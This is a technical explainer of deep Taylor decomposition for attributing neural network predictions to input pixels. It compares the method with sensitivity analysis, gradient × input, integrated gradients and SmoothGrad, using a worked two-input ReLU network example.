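# Deep Taylor decomposition: why it is hard to understand and how it differs from gradient-based explanations

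## The prediction to be explained and the mathematics needed

Deep Taylor decomposition explains a single prediction of a neural network. For example, if a network that detects cars gives a photograph a numerical score for "car", the method divides that score among the photograph's pixels. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers, but the inputs can be any list of numbers.

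Deep Taylor decomposition is a feature attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task these methods share. A trained model maps d input numbers to one prediction, and the method, without changing the model, returns d scores that divide the credit for the prediction among those numbers. The scores hold for one input only, since a patch of blue may count towards "boat" in one photograph and towards nothing in the next. Feature selection instead looks for the features that matter on average over the training data, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) points out. For an image, there is one score per pixel, and one can draw the scores as a second image, called a heatmap.

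### "What makes this image a car?"

The question of which pixels mattered is ambiguous. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish "what makes this image a car?" from "what makes this image more/less a car?". The first question is about the score the network gave, while the second is about how that score would change if someone edited the image slightly.

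The answers can point to different parts of a picture. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* with a photograph of a scooter surrounded by empty street. Sensitivity analysis, which scores each pixel by the squared slope of the output with respect to that pixel, gave large values to the empty street. Those values are correct as a measure of sensitivity, because painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the "scooter" score. But the street as photographed is not evidence of a scooter. A heatmap that divided the score itself among the pixels highlighted only scooter-like structures.

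The linear model 5x₁ + x₂ is a simple example of the same thing. For the input (0, 3), the output is 3. Dividing up the output gives 0 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, since x₁ is zero and adds nothing. The squared slopes are 25 and 1, which puts x₁ far ahead. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports the same pattern in a regression experiment, where plain slopes gave scores close to one to every variable with a linear effect. These scores measure how strongly the model reacts to a variable, but not what the variable added to a particular prediction.

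Both questions are legitimate, and someone who wants to alter an image needs to ask the one about change. However, a single heatmap cannot fully answer both. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) derives this from the fact that a linear model with D inputs has D slopes and a constant, one more number than a heatmap has entries. Deep Taylor decomposition is meant to answer "what makes this image a car?".

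### Neurons, layers and a small example

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training sets the weights and biases. In the networks considered here, the activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps the sum z if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A neuron is called active when its output is positive.

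The following network has two inputs, a hidden layer of two neurons and one output neuron. It serves as the example from here on.

- h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂)
- f = max(0, 3h₁ − 2h₂)

The weights into h₁ are 2 and −1 and its bias is −1. The other two neurons have a bias of zero. For the input x = (2, 1), the hidden neurons compute

h₁ = max(0, 4 − 1 − 1) = 2 and h₂ = max(0, −2 + 3) = 1,

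and the output neuron computes

f = max(0, 3·2 − 2·1) = 4.

All three sums are positive, so all three neurons are active. The prediction to explain is 4, and an explanation consists of two numbers, one for x₁ and one for x₂.

Even here the division is not obvious. The neuron h₂ has a positive activation but lowers the output, because its output weight is −2. The bias also complicates the division. In h₁, the inputs x₁ and x₂ contribute 4 and −1, which sum to 3, but the activation is 2 because of a bias of −1 that belongs to neither input.

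### Slopes and linear regions

The partial derivative of a function with respect to one input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all partial derivatives. The gradient of 5x₁ + x₂ is (5, 1) everywhere, but the gradient of a curved function varies from point to point.

A ReLU network lies between these cases. Its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases, where some neuron switches between active and inactive. The gradient is constant on each flat piece. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) defines the linear region of an input as all the points that can be reached from the input along a path on which the gradient stays the same.

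Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of "linear region" in common use that do not agree. One of their example networks, with six hidden neurons, has three regions under some definitions and seven under another. The definition that gives seven counts inputs that activate different neurons as belonging to different regions, even where the network computes the same linear function on both. Only the gradient matters for a Taylor expansion, so the definition by Sixt and Landgraf is the useful one.

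### The first-order Taylor expansion

A first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at a point x from its value and slope at some other point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + f′(x̃)·(x − x̃)

For example, f(x) = x² − 4 equals 5 at x = 3. The function is zero at x̃ = 2, so this is a root point. The slope is 2x, which is 4 at the root point, so the first-order expansion around it gives 0 + 4·(3 − 2) = 4. The remaining 1 comes from the curvature, which a first-order expansion leaves out.

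Starting nearer to x reduces the error. From x̃ = 2.5 the estimate is 2.25 + 5·0.5 = 4.75. But 2.25 of this is the function's value at x̃, which the expansion does not attribute to any difference between x and x̃. At a root point this first term is zero, so the whole estimate comes from the term that can be attributed to the input. This is why we expand at a root, even though the estimate is less accurate when the nearest root is far away.

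With several inputs, the expansion has one first-order term for each:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃)·(xₚ − x̃ₚ) + ε

Here ∂f/∂xₚ is the partial derivative with respect to input p, and ε collects the higher-order terms. If x̃ is a root point, then f(x̃) = 0, and Montavon and colleagues take each term of the sum as the score of its input. They leave ε out because most of its terms involve several pixels at once, and there is no evident way to divide those terms among the pixels.

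A ReLU function has no curvature within a linear region, so a first-order Taylor expansion is exact there, but not necessarily across regions. Consider max(0, 2x − 4) at x = 3, where the value is 2. Expanding at 2.5 gives the correct value, 1 + 2·0.5 = 2. Expanding at 1, which is a root point, gives 0 + 0·2 = 0, because the slope there is 0 rather than 2. Sixt and Landgraf therefore require the root point to lie in the same linear region as the input, since a neighbouring region can have a very different gradient and the error is then unbounded.

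This creates a small problem because the function is never zero to the right of 2, and at 2 it has a crease and no single slope. The solution is to approach the crease from the active side. At x̃ = 2.001 the value is 0.002 and the slope is still 2, so the expansion assigns 1.998 to the input and leaves only 0.002 unassigned. "Root point" often means a limit of this kind. This is easy to miss, but it matters because the slope is zero at an ordinary root a little further left, so an expansion there would assign nothing to the input.

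### Relevance and the conditions on it

Montavon and colleagues start from a function f that is never negative, where f(x) = 0 indicates that the object is absent. The relevance Rₚ(x) of pixel p is the extent to which the pixel contributes to f(x), and the heatmap is the set of all these values. They then define three properties:

- A heatmap method is conservative if the relevances add up to the output for every input: Σₚ Rₚ(x) = f(x).
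- It is positive if no relevance is ever below zero: Rₚ(x) ≥ 0.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

A consistent method has to return a heatmap of all zeros when f(x) = 0. It cannot assign 5 to one pixel and −5 to another, even though these scores sum to zero.

Many attribution methods satisfy a property close to conservation, usually called completeness, in which the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at some reference input. Positivity is more contentious because, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that no pixel is evidence against the object. The example network violates this assumption. Raising x₂ slightly from 1 lowers h₁ and raises h₂, and both changes lower the output. A positive heatmap can assign x₂ a score of zero, but it cannot show that x₂ counts against the prediction.

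Earlier in the same year, several of the same researchers had leaned towards allowing negative scores. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of dividing up the output of a linear classifier. Suppose there is no bias and two inputs contribute 3 and −1, so the output is 2. One formula divides the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the contributions, which gives 1.5 and 0.5. The other gives 3 and −1. Both conserve the total. Bach and colleagues considered the same-sign scores unrealistic for many classification problems and the signed scores more plausible, but only the same-sign scores are consistent under the definitions above. In a later book chapter, *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues also want signed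 scores, with trees receiving negative relevance when a model classifies a scene as urban.

A consistent heatmap is therefore not necessarily correct. Montavon and colleagues make this point with two trivial heatmaps, one that divides the output equally among all pixels and one that assigns all of it to the first pixel. For the example network, whose output is 4, these are (2, 2) and (4, 0). Both are conservative and positive, hence consistent, yet both can be computed from the output without looking at the weights. Every split of 4 into two non-negative parts is consistent for this input.

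Extra conditions would exclude some of these. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, combine completeness with the requirement that an input with no influence on the function gets a score of zero. This rules out giving every input an equal share. But they prove that the two conditions together determine the scores only for functions of a single input, and they find no consensus on what a correct attribution is. Four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, a rival method from game theory. Sixt and Landgraf note that deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result.

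Montavon and colleagues accept that nobody can list every property a good heatmap should have, and they leave the rest to the choice of algorithm. The Taylor expansion is supposed to supply what the definitions do not, but it only narrows the options. For example, the function x₁x₂ has the value 1 at the point (1, 1). Expanding at the root (1, 0) gives all the relevance to x₂, and expanding at the root (0, 1) gives it all to x₁. Both heatmaps are consistent. At the root (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so neither input gets any relevance. Sarpong and Commey use the same function with a different attribution method and also get different scores from different reference points. They consider each answer valid relative to its reference. Much of the explanation in deep Taylor decomposition therefore depends on how one picks the root.

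### From hand-picked rules to derived ones

The method grew out of layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed in July 2015. That procedure passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, using a formula (a propagation rule) to split each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it. Bach and colleagues defined the procedure by constraints, chiefly that the shares in each layer add up to the same total, and acknowledged that different algorithms could satisfy them. They also discussed a Taylor expansion around a root point, but as a separate way to produce a heatmap.

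Montavon and colleagues wanted to join the two. They thought the choice among possible rules had been mainly heuristic and lacked a strong theoretical justification. They proposed treating the relevance of each neuron as a function of the layer below, expanding that function around a root point, and deriving the rule from the first-order terms. Several of the resulting rules closely resemble the earlier ones, with particular values for parameters that Bach and colleagues had set by hand. The new element was therefore mainly the argument for the rules, which later authors cited as a reason to trust the heatmaps.

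## Explaining the whole network with one expansion

The most direct use of a Taylor expansion treats the whole network as a single function and expands it once. Each input's score is then its gradient multiplied by a displacement, which is the difference between the input's actual value and its value at the point of expansion. Sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and simple Taylor decomposition all have this form, but they differ in where they expand the function and in the displacement they use.

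In the example network, all three neurons are active at x = (2, 1), so we can substitute the hidden sums into the output:

f = 3(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) − 2(−x₁ + 3x₂) = 8x₁ − 9x₂ − 3

This formula holds throughout the linear region containing x. The gradient there is (8, −9), and the output at x is 16 − 9 − 3 = 4. All three methods use this gradient but return very different scores.

### Sensitivity analysis

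The squared slopes that sensitivity analysis takes at the actual input do not look like terms of a Taylor expansion, because there is no visible displacement. Montavon and colleagues recover one by expanding at a point ξ very slightly downhill from x. The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, so the steepest way down is the opposite direction:

ξ = x − δ·∇f(x)

Here δ is a tiny positive number. The displacement x − ξ is then δ·∇f(x), which means that the gradient multiplies itself:

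f(x) = f(ξ) + Σₚ δ·(∂f/∂xₚ)²

The expansion has no error term because such a small step stays inside the linear region. The factor δ is the same for every input, and dropping it leaves the sensitivity scores.

With δ = 0.001, the expansion point in the example is (1.992, 1.009), where the output is 3.855. The first-order terms are 0.064 and 0.081, which together account for 0.145 of the output of 4. The remaining 96% is f(ξ), which the method does not assign to any input. A smaller δ leaves even more unassigned. Montavon and colleagues therefore consider only the relative sizes of the scores meaningful.

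Without δ, the scores are (64, 81). They sum to 145, the squared length of the gradient. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues say that such scores decompose the function's local variation rather than its value. If the input moves to (1.9, 1.1), the output falls from 4 to 2.3, but the scores are still 64 and 81 because the gradient has not changed. Squaring also removes the sign, so x₂ gets the higher score even though raising x₂ lowers the output.

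*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives an example of this. For a photograph that a GoogLeNet network classified as a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay outside the camera. To test whether the network relied on those pixels, the researchers set the areas to the left of and above the camera to zero and computed the gradients again. Most of the high-gradient pixels were still outside the camera. This is a single image, and the gradients may still have been correct, because adding new shapes to a blank area can change the score, as with the empty street around the scooter. But the result does show that a large gradient is poor evidence that a pixel's existing content mattered.

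### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies the value of each input feature by the partial derivative for that feature, evaluated at the actual input. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues derive it from a root point for networks where f(tx) = t·f(x) for every t ≥ 0, so halving all the inputs halves the output. ReLU networks without biases have this property. Multiplying all inputs by a positive t multiplies every weighted sum in the first layer by t and preserves its sign. The same neurons therefore stay active and their outputs also scale by t, so the same holds for each later layer.

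This makes it easy to find a root. The output at εx is ε·f(x), which is close to zero when ε is close to zero. The gradient is the same as at x, since εx lies in the same linear region, and the displacement x − εx is almost x. In the limit, each score is the partial derivative times the input value, and the scores sum exactly to f(x).

We can check this by removing the bias of −1 from h₁. The hidden activations at (2, 1) become 3 and 1, and the output becomes 3·3 − 2·1 = 7. The gradient is still (8, −9), so gradient × input gives (16, −9), which sums to 7, the same as the output. If we divide the input by 100, the output is 0.07.

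When we put the bias back, the scores are still (16, −9) and still sum to 7, but the output is 4. The missing −3 is the bias of −1 multiplied by the weight of 3 from h₁ to the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* proves the general version for ReLU networks:

f(x) = Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ)·xₚ + Σₖ (∂f/∂bₖ)·bₖ

The second sum runs over all the biases bₖ, which must include implicit biases such as the running averages that batch normalisation subtracts from a layer's values. In practical networks, the implicit biases were often much larger than the explicit ones, so the gap between the scores and the output may not be small.

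Sarpong and Commey write that gradient × input is complete only when f is linear. This is too strict, because the scores also sum to the output of a ReLU network without biases, which is not linear. But most trained networks have biases, and a heatmap has no entry for them. The paper that proved the formula also proposes FullGrad, which draws the bias terms of convolutional layers as images and adds them to the heatmap. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the implementation drops the bias terms of fully connected layers and enlarges the smaller maps to the size of the image, so it departs from the exact formula.

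As the input moves from x towards the origin, the output at tx is 7t − 3. This reaches zero at t = 3/7, so the root on this line is about (0.86, 0.43), short of the origin. An expansion there multiplies the gradient by four sevenths of x and gives (9.14, −5.14), which sums to 4, the output at x. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the whole of x, so its scores sum to 7 instead of 4.

The scores also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose we record x₂ as its difference from 1, so its value becomes 0 instead of 1, and adjust the biases to keep every prediction the same. The gradient does not change, but gradient × input goes from (16, −9) to (16, 0). *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an image of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the heatmap can never highlight the ball, even when the classifier recognises it. The paper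 also notes that an edge in the photograph can create an edge in the heatmap when the gradient has none. But it considers the multiplication sensible for measuring each input's contribution to the total score, since in a linear model that contribution is the weight times the input.

Multiplying the gradient by the input cannot help where the gradient is zero. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) trained a network on DNA sequences 200 letters long. Positive sequences contained both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one. In the example sequence they show, gradient × input missed GATA, even though the positive class requires it. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, found both patterns.

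### Simple Taylor decomposition

Simple Taylor decomposition expands the whole network around a root point x̃, so each input's score is the slope at x̃ multiplied by xₚ − x̃ₚ.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that detects buildings. The input is a photograph of a building with trees and sky. The root point is the same photograph with the building blurred so much that the network no longer detects it. Subtracting the root point from the input cancels the trees and sky and leaves only the building. The gradient at the root point measures how much the building score responds to each pixel. Multiplying this gradient by the difference gives large values only for pixels that differ between the two photographs and affect the score, so the heatmap shows the building.

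A good root point therefore removes the object and changes as little else as possible. Montavon and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem, which is to find the root nearest to x:

minimise ‖ξ − x‖² subject to f(ξ) = 0 and ξ ∈ 𝒳

Here ξ is a candidate point, 𝒳 is the input domain (the set of inputs that can occur), and ‖ξ − x‖ is the straight-line distance between ξ and x. When f is smooth and the domain imposes no limits, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as x − x̃. Each slope then has the same sign as its displacement, so no score is negative. The scores need not sum to f(x), because the higher-order terms may be nonzero.

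The meaning of the scores depends on what an output of zero means. In Montavon and colleagues' setting, it means that the object is absent. Bach and colleagues use negative outputs for absence and positive outputs for presence, so the classifier is most uncertain at zero. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* interprets zero the same way for a network whose raw output passes through a sigmoid, a function that turns it into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The scores then explain what moved the prediction away from 50%, and the reference image may contain the object.

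In the example network, the root points in the linear region of x lie on the line 8x₁ − 9x₂ = 3. The nearest one is straight downhill from x, the direction sensitivity analysis also uses. Sensitivity analysis takes an infinitesimal step, whereas the nearest-root search continues until the output is zero. Its step is δ = 4/145, which ends at about (1.78, 1.25). This root is on a crease, so we take the gradient from the active side, as at other creases, where it is (8, −9). The displacement from the root to x is about (0.22, −0.25), and the scores are about (1.77, 2.23), which sum to 4.

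These scores are the sensitivity scores 64 and 81, scaled down to sum to 4. The same happens whenever the nearest root is in the input's linear region and the input domain does not restrict the search. Conservation then changes the total but not the ranking, so a heatmap that sums to the output can still rank the inputs by how strongly the output reacts to them. Ranking inputs this way was the main objection to sensitivity analysis.

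The positive score of x₂ is also easy to misread, because x₂ lowers the output. The score is positive because x₂ is 1 in the actual input but 1.25 at the root, and the lower value raises the output. The displacement here is something missing, whereas in the building example it was something present in the photograph. Other roots on the same line give different scores. Lowering x₁ alone to 1.5 gives (4, 0), and raising x₂ alone to about 1.44 gives (0, 4). The gradient is the same in all these cases, so the scores differ only because the displacements differ.

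Montavon and colleagues compared sensitivity analysis and nearest-root Taylor decomposition in 2015 on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to output 100 if one of the digits was 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Both methods put most of the relevance on the correct digit, but sensitivity analysis also assigned considerable relevance to the empty border of the image. Nearest-root decomposition was more selective but lost a large fraction of the relevance. The researchers had accepted any point where the output was below a tenth of its original value as a root. Within a single linear region, the decomposition would have lost only about a tenth of the relevance. The larger loss suggests that many of the roots lay in other regions, even in such a shallow network.

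### A gradient at the input and a gradient at a root

People often confuse gradient × input with a Taylor expansion at the origin, since both multiply a gradient by x. For example, Sarpong and Commey call gradient × input the first-order term of the expansion "around the origin", but their formula uses the gradient at x. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it more accurately as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. This estimate uses an expansion around x to predict the output at the origin.

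The two differ in the example network. Near the origin, the bias switches h₁ off, and the output and gradient are both zero. The origin is a root point, but an expansion there gives every input a score of zero. The expansion around x predicts that the output will fall by 7, from 4 to −3, when the input goes to zero. It actually falls by 4, because h₁ cannot go below zero. At the origin, its weighted sum is −1, but its activation is 0.

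| Method | Where the gradient comes from | What multiplies it | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | the input | the gradient itself | 64, 81 | 145 |
| Gradient × input | the input | the input | 16, −9 | 7 |
| Taylor expansion at the nearest root | the root | input minus root | 1.77, 2.23 | 4 |
| Taylor expansion at the origin | the origin | the input | 0, 0 | 0 |

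For the building detector, the gradient at the input describes how the output would change if someone slightly edited a photograph in which the network already recognises a building. The gradient at a root starts from a photograph without the building and describes which pixels would begin to bring it back. The two gradients are equal if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, and only then is it safe to substitute one for the other.

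### Obstacles in deep networks

The first obstacle is that a suitable root may not exist. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0. The flat region contains no root, so the Taylor expansion must use the only root, x = 0. The slope there is 1 and the displacement is 2, so the Taylor score is 2. Neither score matches the output of 1.

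*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in large networks. Some neurons respond to only a few inputs and others to a wide range, so the prediction is a sum of local and global effects. The path from a root to the input crosses from one kind of effect to the other, and a single linear expansion cannot approximate the function along the whole path. In a ReLU network, the "higher-order terms" that the expansion omits come from creases between linear regions, not from smooth curvature.

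Another difficulty is that the search for the nearest root is iterative and evaluates the network and its gradient many times, whereas sensitivity analysis needs only one gradient. The problem can also be non-convex, so a search that keeps improving its current solution may stop at a root that is not the nearest, or find none.

A better search algorithm would not necessarily help, because the nearest root may be an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but gets a very different output. Samek and colleagues attribute this partly to the number of pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and many small changes can add up to a large one. If the output had a slope of 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to every pixel, shifting each pixel by just 0.02 in the right direction would lower the output by about 10. Nobody would notice such a shift if pixel values ran from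 0 to 1. The difference between the input and this root would look like faint noise spread over the whole image, and the building would still be there. The blurred photograph that motivates the formal criterion is also a root, but it is much further away, so a search for the nearest root would not find it.

Gradients in deep networks can also be very noisy. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) measured the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, using networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. With one hidden layer, the slopes resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are similar. With 24 layers, they resembled white noise, in which one value carries no information about the next. The paper also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs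 is 1/2ᴸ for a neuron L layers below the output, which is about 0.001 at ten layers.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output, slow this down considerably. With batch normalisation and suitable rescaling, the correlation falls roughly in proportion to 1/√L. More importantly, the analysis applies to networks with random weights before training, so it does not show how noisy the gradients are in a trained classifier. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns.

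Evidence from trained networks is more direct, although it consists mostly of illustrations. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image such a short distance in a random direction that the first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image on the way correctly. The partial derivatives for a single pixel still changed substantially. Samek and colleagues ran the image classifier VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much more quickly than the score itself. A heatmap based on this gradient could look quite different from one frame to the next.

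Sixt and Landgraf think the noise reflects a more general problem, which is that the linear regions are tiny. In the worst case, their number grows exponentially with depth. The root has to be in the same region as the input, so there may be very little room to search for one. Trained networks may not come close to this worst case, but small regions matter even in the example. The nearest root is about 0.33 away from x, while the nearest crease, where h₂ switches off, is only about 0.32 away in another direction. If x₂ drops from 1 to 0.6, the input crosses that crease and the gradient changes from (8, −9) to (6, −3). The sensitivity scores change from (64, 81) to (36, 9), so x₁ now scores much higher than x₂.

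### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Two popular methods try to improve on a single gradient by averaging many of them. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input x̃, called the baseline, to x. It then multiplies the average by the displacement:

Rₚ(x) = (xₚ − x̃ₚ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃ + t(x − x̃)) dt

The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x̃), because adding up slopes along a path gives the total rise. This holds even when the path crosses creases, so the baseline does not have to share a linear region with the input. For the flat function above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope of 0.5 times the displacement of 2 gives the correct total of 1. In the example network, with the origin as the baseline, the gradient is zero for the first three sevenths of the path and (8, −9) for the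 rest. The scores are about (9.14, −5.14), the same as for the root on that path.

We still have to choose a reference, or baseline. For images, it is usually black, a choice that Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*. Dark objects tend to disappear from the heatmap, as they do with gradient × input, and a black image is unlike anything in the training data. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the most highly ranked patches with random values and measured how far the classifier's score fell. For DenseNet121, the area under the resulting curve (lower is better) was 23.63 with the black baseline and 21.51 with a baseline of random noise. Noise did somewhat better, but they note that it is just as unfamiliar to the network. They suspect that no single baseline suits every image.

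*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* raises a different objection, using a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With the origin as the baseline, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The ranking reverses even though both points are in the region where the output is more sensitive to x₁. The paper presents this as counterintuitive. The reversal is a problem if the scores are supposed to measure sensitivity, but it is defensible if they are supposed to divide the output between the inputs, because most of the path from the origin to (1.5, 1.5) is in the region where x₂ has the larger weight.

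SmoothGrad addresses noisy gradients by adding random noise to the input many times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy and averaging the results. In the example, the gradients at (2, 1) and (2, 0.6), which are in different regions, would average to (7, −6). Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that more than 50 samples made little visible difference. They judged the heatmaps by eye because there was no correct answer to compare them with. Clearer heatmaps are not necessarily more accurate, and Smilkov and colleagues say the improvement could have causes other than less noisy gradients.

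Sarpong and Commey show that SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, in which each output is averaged over nearby inputs. If one averages absolute values instead, as is also common, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network. In either case, SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, and its scores do not generally sum to the output. According to *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), gradient × input is not invariant to a transformation of the inputs, and applying SmoothGrad does not fix this.

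Goh and colleagues combine the two ideas in SmoothTaylor, which averages Taylor terms over many noisy copies of the input. The copies must be close enough to x for the expansion to be accurate, but far enough away to fall in many different linear regions, so that the noise in the gradients cancels. They call these copies "roots", although the output there is close to f(x), not zero. The terms therefore add up to the small difference between the two outputs, not to the prediction itself. The heatmaps were less noisy than those of integrated gradients and better at finding the pixels that affected the score, but this improvement came from no longer requiring a root point where the output is zero.

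Integrated gradients keeps a fixed reference but still has the adversarial problem. When Samek and colleagues removed pixels from images in the order integrated gradients ranked them, the output initially fell faster than with the other methods they tested. Removing 10% of the pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain Dog eliminated most of the score, though the dog still looked almost intact. The method had found the pixels the network was most sensitive to, but not the whole pattern that made the image a dog. Deep Taylor decomposition approaches these obstacles differently, keeping the root point but expanding much simpler functions, one for each neuron.

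## Choosing a root point within the allowed inputs

A single ReLU neuron has many roots, and finding one is easy, but choosing between them is hard. For the neuron h₁ in the example, every point on the line 2x₁ − x₂ = 1 is a root where the neuron is just switching on, and different points divide the relevance differently between x₁ and x₂. With three inputs these roots form a plane, and with more inputs a hyperplane. To pick one, Montavon and colleagues use the input domain to guide their choice of search direction, then move from the actual input in that direction until the neuron's output reaches zero.

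### The relevance of a hidden neuron

They derive their rules for a small type of network, in which one layer of ReLU neurons feeds an output that simply adds up the activations:

hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ) and f = Σⱼ hⱼ

Every bias bⱼ has to be zero or negative. The relevance of the output is f itself, and the first step is to divide it among the hidden neurons. A root here is a set of activations that sum to zero. ReLU neurons cannot output negative values, so the only root the hidden layer could produce is the one where all activations are zero. This excludes other roots of the sum, such as (1, −1). The slope of f with respect to each activation is 1 and the displacement from the root is hⱼ, so the relevance of each hidden neuron equals its activation, Rⱼ = hⱼ.

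The second step divides each Rⱼ among the inputs. Since Rⱼ = hⱼ, the function to expand is the ReLU neuron itself. We can use h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) from the example for this. At x = (2, 1) its activation is 2, so its relevance is also 2. (In the full example network, h₁ has a weight of 3 into the output, which we ignore for now.)

### From a search direction to a propagation rule

Take one active neuron with weights wᵢ, bias b and relevance R = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b. If we start at x and move a distance set by t along a direction v, we reach the point

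x̃ = x − t·v

The weighted sum at this point is R − t·Σₖ vₖwₖ, which is zero when

t = R / Σₖ vₖwₖ

The Taylor term for input i is the slope multiplied by the displacement. The slope is wᵢ, as long as we take it from the side where the neuron is active, and the displacement xᵢ − x̃ᵢ is t·vᵢ. Substituting t gives the general rule:

Rᵢ = (vᵢwᵢ / Σₖ vₖwₖ) · R

An inactive neuron has no relevance to divide among its inputs. If an input feeds several neurons, its score is the sum of the shares it receives from them.

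The length of v does not matter, because doubling v halves t. A direction with Σₖ vₖwₖ = 0 does not work, because it runs parallel to the plane of roots. For any other direction the fractions sum to 1, so the rule conserves relevance even when v is a poor choice. Positivity is harder to satisfy, because every product vᵢwᵢ must either be zero or have the same sign as the sum of the products.

Neither the root nor a derivative appears explicitly in the general rule, so it is easy to mistake the rule for a formula that someone made up. The derivative is the weight wᵢ, and the root disappeared when we replaced t with its value. Users therefore don't have to compute the roots, but they can also apply a rule without noticing that its root lies outside the allowed inputs.

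### Four search directions

**Any real input: the w² rule.** If the inputs can take any value, we can use the root nearest to x. The shortest path to a plane is perpendicular to it, which here means along the weights, so v = w:

Rᵢ = (wᵢ² / Σₖ wₖ²) · R

For h₁, the squared weights are 4 and 1, and t = 2/5. The root is (1.2, 1.4), and the scores are (1.6, 0.4). The input values do not appear in the fractions. Montavon and colleagues note that this resembles older importance measures that use absolute weights, but point out that R changes from one input to the next, so the heatmap is still specific to the prediction. But two images that give each hidden neuron the same activation will get identical heatmaps, even if their bright pixels are in different places.

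**Towards the origin: the z rule.** Here v = x, so all inputs shrink in the same proportion:

Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ / Σₖ xₖwₖ) · R

The two inputs contribute 4 and −1 to h₁, for a total of 3. The root is (2/3, 1/3) and the scores are (8/3, −2/3). The z rule produces negative relevance whenever an active neuron receives a positive input through a negative weight, as with x₂ here. Montavon and colleagues, who take the z rule from Bach and colleagues, prove consistency for the w², z⁺ and z^B rules but not for the z rule.

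This rule also shows why the biases must not be positive. With a bias of zero or less, the neuron is off at the origin, so there must be a root on the path from x to the origin. Sixt and Landgraf correctly object that the origin itself is not a valid root when the bias is negative, because the gradient there is zero. The z rule still holds for a single neuron, because its derivation uses the first root on the path, which for h₁ is (2/3, 1/3).

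**Non-negative activations: the z⁺ rule.** If the inputs come from an earlier ReLU layer, they cannot be negative. The nearest root may then be out of reach. For example, if an input is 0 and has a positive weight, the w² rule would move it below zero. The z⁺ rule avoids this by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights and leaving the others alone. In other words, vᵢ = xᵢ where wᵢ is positive and vᵢ = 0 elsewhere:

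Rᵢ = (xᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖ⁺) · R

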